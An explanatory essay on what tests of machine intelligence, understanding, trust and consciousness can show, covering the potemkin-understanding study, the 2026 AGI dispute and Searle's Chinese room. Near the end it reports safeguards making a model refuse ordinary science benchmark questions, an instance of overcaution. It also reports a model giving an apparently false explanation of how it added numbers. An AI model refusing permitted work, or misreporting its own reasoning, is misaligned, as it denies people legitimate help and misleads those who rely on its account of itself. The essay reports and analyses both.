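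Suppose that intelligent candidates fail an explanation test 74% of the time, the share of switched photographs that people never noticed, and that unintelligent ones always fail. Someone who began by thinking a machine equally likely to be intelligent or not should still, after it fails, put the probability that it is intelligent at

0.74 / (0.74 + 1) ≈ 43%.

The failure has lowered the probability by only seven percentage points.

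The same reply works much better for a test of trust. A hospital may have good reason to be stricter with a diagnostic system than with its doctors. A doctor with a bad habit affects her own patients, but a flaw in a popular model could affect patients in every hospital that uses it.

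## What would passing such a test show?

Passing a test could show a hospital that it can rely on a system's diagnoses without showing a psychologist whether the system reasons as people do, or a philosopher whether it understands medicine. People already disagree about what passing Turing's test shows. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some who believe language models have passed it infer that the models show signs of thinking, while others say they passed without being intelligent.

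A pass supports a conclusion only if a machine would probably have failed had the conclusion been false. In terms of odds,

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false).

Passing the test is no evidence of understanding if machines that understand nothing pass as often as machines that understand. It might still be good evidence of something else. People draw at least five conclusions from a pass, and each needs its own additional premise.

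| Conclusion | Criterion that bears on it most | Further premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It reasons as people do | Matching people's judgements, mistakes and inner processes | A different way of reasoning would not match them so closely |
| It is intelligent | Solving unfamiliar problems of many kinds | The problems cover enough of what we mean by intelligence |
| It understands | Explaining an idea and applying it to new cases | Nothing could do both reliably without understanding |
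| It can be trusted | Faithful explanations and a good record | The reasons are good ones and will hold up in new cases |
| It is conscious | Introspection, at most | A theory of which processes involve experience |

A high score on a reasoning test can be evidence that a machine does not reason as people do. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on questions about everyday causes and effects. People got 71% right, and the models tended to get the same questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their answers resembled people's less closely. The shared mistakes are some evidence that people and models reason in a similar way. They could also come from training on human-written text, although the resemblance barely weakened when the researchers controlled for how common the wording was.

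### The 2026 dispute over general intelligence

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that machines with general intelligence already exist. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. The researchers' main argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we should judge machines as we judge other people. We decide whether other people understand from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles it, but the evidence accumulates.

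The essay sorts the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson, who described it for the university. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. By the essay's account, the leading models had reached the first two levels, and few people reach the third. The essay also rejects requirements that would disqualify some intelligent people. For example, it doesn't require a machine to have a body that moves, because Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

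The critics include Gary Marcus, who led the 2015 effort to replace Turing's test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue that "general" originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that scores on familiar tests don't establish this. They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even ones they had never seen, but few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

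Newer results have weakened some of the critics' evidence. The critics said that AI's solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős came mostly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and that models struggled with long reasoning and with novelty. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished physics problems, each about a day's work for a top physicist. GPT-6.2 Astra has also scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves. The critics also objected that models have no lasting goals and rely on people to set their tasks, which applies however hard the tasks are. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked.

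Part of the dispute is about which standard to use. Marcus also helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Almost every adult can do this, so it is not a superhuman demand. But a commenter on Daily Nous compares models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory, and doesn't think that such a deficit means someone lacks general intelligence. If the commenter is right, a model with poor memory may be intelligent even if it can't match a well-educated adult.

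In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could also do these tasks. Like Block's memorising machine, this example counts against a definition of intelligence but gives an examiner little reason to doubt a real machine.

Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. You can normally tell at a glance that something in a grocer's shop is fruit. But a glance wouldn't be enough if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations and that the shop might stock them. Similarly, we know that engineers trained language models on human writing, so humanlike output is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person. This is a good reason to examine how a model works inside, or at least to test it further, but not to conclude in advance that it isn't intelligent.

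Chen and colleagues reply that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already given. We can do this only because we know which human abilities usually occur together. For example, a person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one, so an examiner need only ask for the explanation. The examiner can't assume this of a machine and has to test both abilities.

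### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask both questions. They first explain why a short exam can work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people do so in only a few orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every mistake a person is likely to make.

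Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f\* be the correct way of sorting examples into valid and invalid ones, and let f be the way a candidate sorts them. A set S is a keystone if, for every f that a person might have,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*.

A machine may have an f that no person would have, so it could agree with f\* on every question in S and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to make the lines rhyme in a poem of that form and, when asked, recognised that they didn't rhyme.

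The study tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers, all models | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1), 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
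| Generate | Write a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | Fill a gap in a haiku | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The paper reports 55% for classification because it doubles that figure, so that random guessing would score 100%. The table gives the undoubled rate.

A model could fail these tasks because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like the person with the 5-8-5 haikus. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately whether it was an example. The models' answers contradicted what they had produced about 11% of the time on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Some models evidently did not apply a single idea of the concept, right or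 wrong, throughout.

The study's main weakness is that no people took the test. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post understates the models' failure rates, though, because it halves all three when the paper had doubled only one. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that some of the mistakes are ones nobody who understood the concept would make, but their examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

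In another example, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked its own answer wrong. Many people who know what a third cousin is would lose count of the generations at the same point. The answer key for psychological biases was also partly a matter of opinion. Three psychologists judged whether a Reddit poster showed a bias such as naive cynicism, and the majority view counted as correct.

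Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test. When they also required correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, performance on further examples was only modestly better. Their finding that models can define concepts they then misapply seems sound, even if the exact rates are hard to interpret.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026, but related studies suggest that the strongest models have a smaller gap of this general kind. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on 400 real-life human rights scenarios. Every model was better at understanding the situation than at reasoning about what could be done. Scores dropped by 24% on average, but by only 5% for the best model, GPT-6.1-sol. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work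 out the rules of an invented world and then use them. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its five trials, both times because it lost or distorted a rule it had already stated correctly. Five trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the problem had not disappeared.

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, tried to measure the gap without human examiners. A model explains a topic, writes multiple-choice questions based on its explanation, and later answers them without seeing the explanation. It did worse on these questions than on a standard exam. But the model also wrote the answer key, so a low score may only mean that it wrote bad questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a more specific measure of how often a model applies the same concept when producing an example and when later judging one. Even a perfect score would show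 only that the model was consistent, as the person with the 5-8-5 haikus would be.

A model that fails to apply a concept may still understand it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which the sentences of a passage had to form a palindrome. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, which showed that it grasped the pattern, but it was off by one word in two of the three pairs of sentences. Llama 405B got full marks by copying its first three sentences in reverse order. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can write out the right algorithm and then fail to carry it out. They get the right result when a separate program runs the algorithm, which suggests that they knew what to do but lost track while doing it.

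Human experts, by contrast, can often do things they cannot explain. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares the craftsman, who is at least honest in staying silent, with the language model, which explains fluently whether or not it has the skill. An examiner who wants evidence of understanding should therefore ask for both an explanation and its application to cases the explanation doesn't already cover.

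### The Chinese room

Even a machine that defined and applied every concept perfectly would not have satisfied the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English and piles of Chinese writing, which he could not read. People outside pass him stories and questions about them, all in Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. Suppose one story is about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle passes out the characters for "no". His answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running those rules as a program would have nothing he lacks, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

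Adding an explanation requirement makes no difference to Searle's Chinese room argument, because if rules can produce the answers, they can produce the explanations too. Somebody outside the room might ask, in Chinese, how Searle knows that the man in the story didn't eat the hamburger. Searle looks up the shapes of the characters in his rulebook and passes out a sentence saying that people don't eat burnt food and that the man left angry. This is a good reason, but Searle doesn't know that he has given one, or that anyone asked.

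The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the understanding would belong to the whole system. On this view, his failure to understand Chinese is no more surprising than a single neuron's failure to understand English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

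Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man would then have two separate sets of abilities. If asked about the hamburger in English, he would say he knows nothing about it, but he would answer correctly in Chinese. His sincere denial is evidence about the abilities he uses in English, but not obviously about the others. This leaves a gap in Searle's argument, because the system may understand something that the man does not, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

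Suppose an inspector checks whether the explanation is faithful. She reads the rulebook and the notes, and finds that the rules did combine a symbol for "burnt" with one for "angry" to reach the answer. When she changes "burnt" to "delicious" and has the man leave happy, the answer changes too. This would not change Searle's mind, since he could carry out those steps, like any others, without understanding the symbols. He denies that manipulating symbols, however well organised the process, is sufficient for understanding.

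The check is more useful to someone who accepts the systems reply. It can distinguish a rulebook for working out what happened in the story from one that lists stock replies, and only the first is a serious candidate for understanding. But the inspector needs the right kind of account. Searle could accurately explain in English that he matched some shapes on page 412 and copied out the ones beside them, and she would learn nothing about whether the system understood the story.

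### Bad reasons and right answers

A faithful explanation can show that a machine should not be trusted. Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and truthfully explains that it did so because the image came from a portable scanner. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so this clue often works and the diagnosis may well be right. But the system would be just as likely to diagnose pneumonia in a patient who was in bed with a broken hip. The explanation would pass a test of faithfulness and also give a hospital good reason to reject the system.

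In the opposite case, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95, but its explanation that it carried the one is apparently false. Someone who only wants sums can rely on the model if it has a good record on them, but can't rely on its explanations to learn how it adds. A judge who compared explanations with the system's internal rules, as Stacewicz and Sołoducha require, would catch the false one. That comparison alone would not count against the X-ray system.

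Trust therefore also requires that the reasons be good and stay good when circumstances change. Results on ordinary cases may not show whether they do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts anyway.

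Even accurate answers can be a warning sign. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests in which models remained accurate when key inputs were missing. If a model gives the right diagnosis without seeing the scan, it must be using other information, and the doctors who use the model need to know whether that information will be available for the next patient.

### Consciousness

Nobody designed these criteria to detect consciousness. Experiments on introspection come closest, because they test whether a model's report depends on the internal state it describes. But a car's fuel gauge also meets that condition, so meeting it is not enough to show that a machine has experiences. That conclusion would also require a theory of which internal processes involve experience, and researchers do not agree on one.

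The machine's own testimony is little help in deciding whether it has feelings, because it learned from human writing how people describe theirs, and later training may have taught it to deny having any. An examiner who asks how it knows will get more text from the same source. With most explanations, researchers can check whether the stated cause affected the answer. If a machine says it wrote a sad poem because it felt sad, they might find an internal state that represents sadness and show that it changed the poem, but they would still not know whether the state felt like anything.

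A machine might also be intelligent without being conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher David Chalmers' speculation that GPT-3 suggested "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". If such a path exists, Jefferson was right that a sonnet doesn't prove that the machine felt anything, but wrong to think this settled whether the machine could equal a brain.

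### What a failure shows

A machine can fail any of these tests for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which an interrogator in Turing's game could expose by asking "Are you a machine?". Other criteria have similar problems, and in each case an examiner can check whether the failure reflects a lack of intelligence.

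| Criterion | An unrelated reason for failing | What the examiner could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | The machine won't pretend to be a person | Drop the pretence and judge the answers |
| Explanation | The machine can do the task but has no access to how it did it | Accept "I don't know" and ask for a justification |
| Inner process | It works differently from a brain, or the researchers' tools missed the mechanism | Test whether the method works on new problems |
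| Abilities | Safety rules or the test software got in the way | Count refusals separately and change the software |

Refusals can greatly change a model's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the company Vals AI in which Anthropic's safeguards stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering some questions. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the questions it refused. Counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. Because the lower score counts refusals as wrong answers and the higher one includes another model's answers, neither measures what Claude Fable 5 knew.

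Animal researchers have made this mistake before. Pres and colleagues recount how early researchers went from imagining themselves in an animal's place to treating animals as little more than automatons. They cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning against confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of absence. Elephants, for example, had failed to recognise themselves in mirrors much smaller than their bodies. When de Waal and two colleagues gave three elephants a very large mirror in 2006, one repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the reflection.

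A machine's blunders are especially easy to misread. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same field. We would doubt the judgement of a person who couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence, because in people that failure usually comes with others. Mancoridis and colleagues showed that a model's correct definition doesn't guarantee the abilities that would accompany it in a person. For the same reason, an absurd mistake doesn't show that a model lacks the abilities a person who made it would lack.
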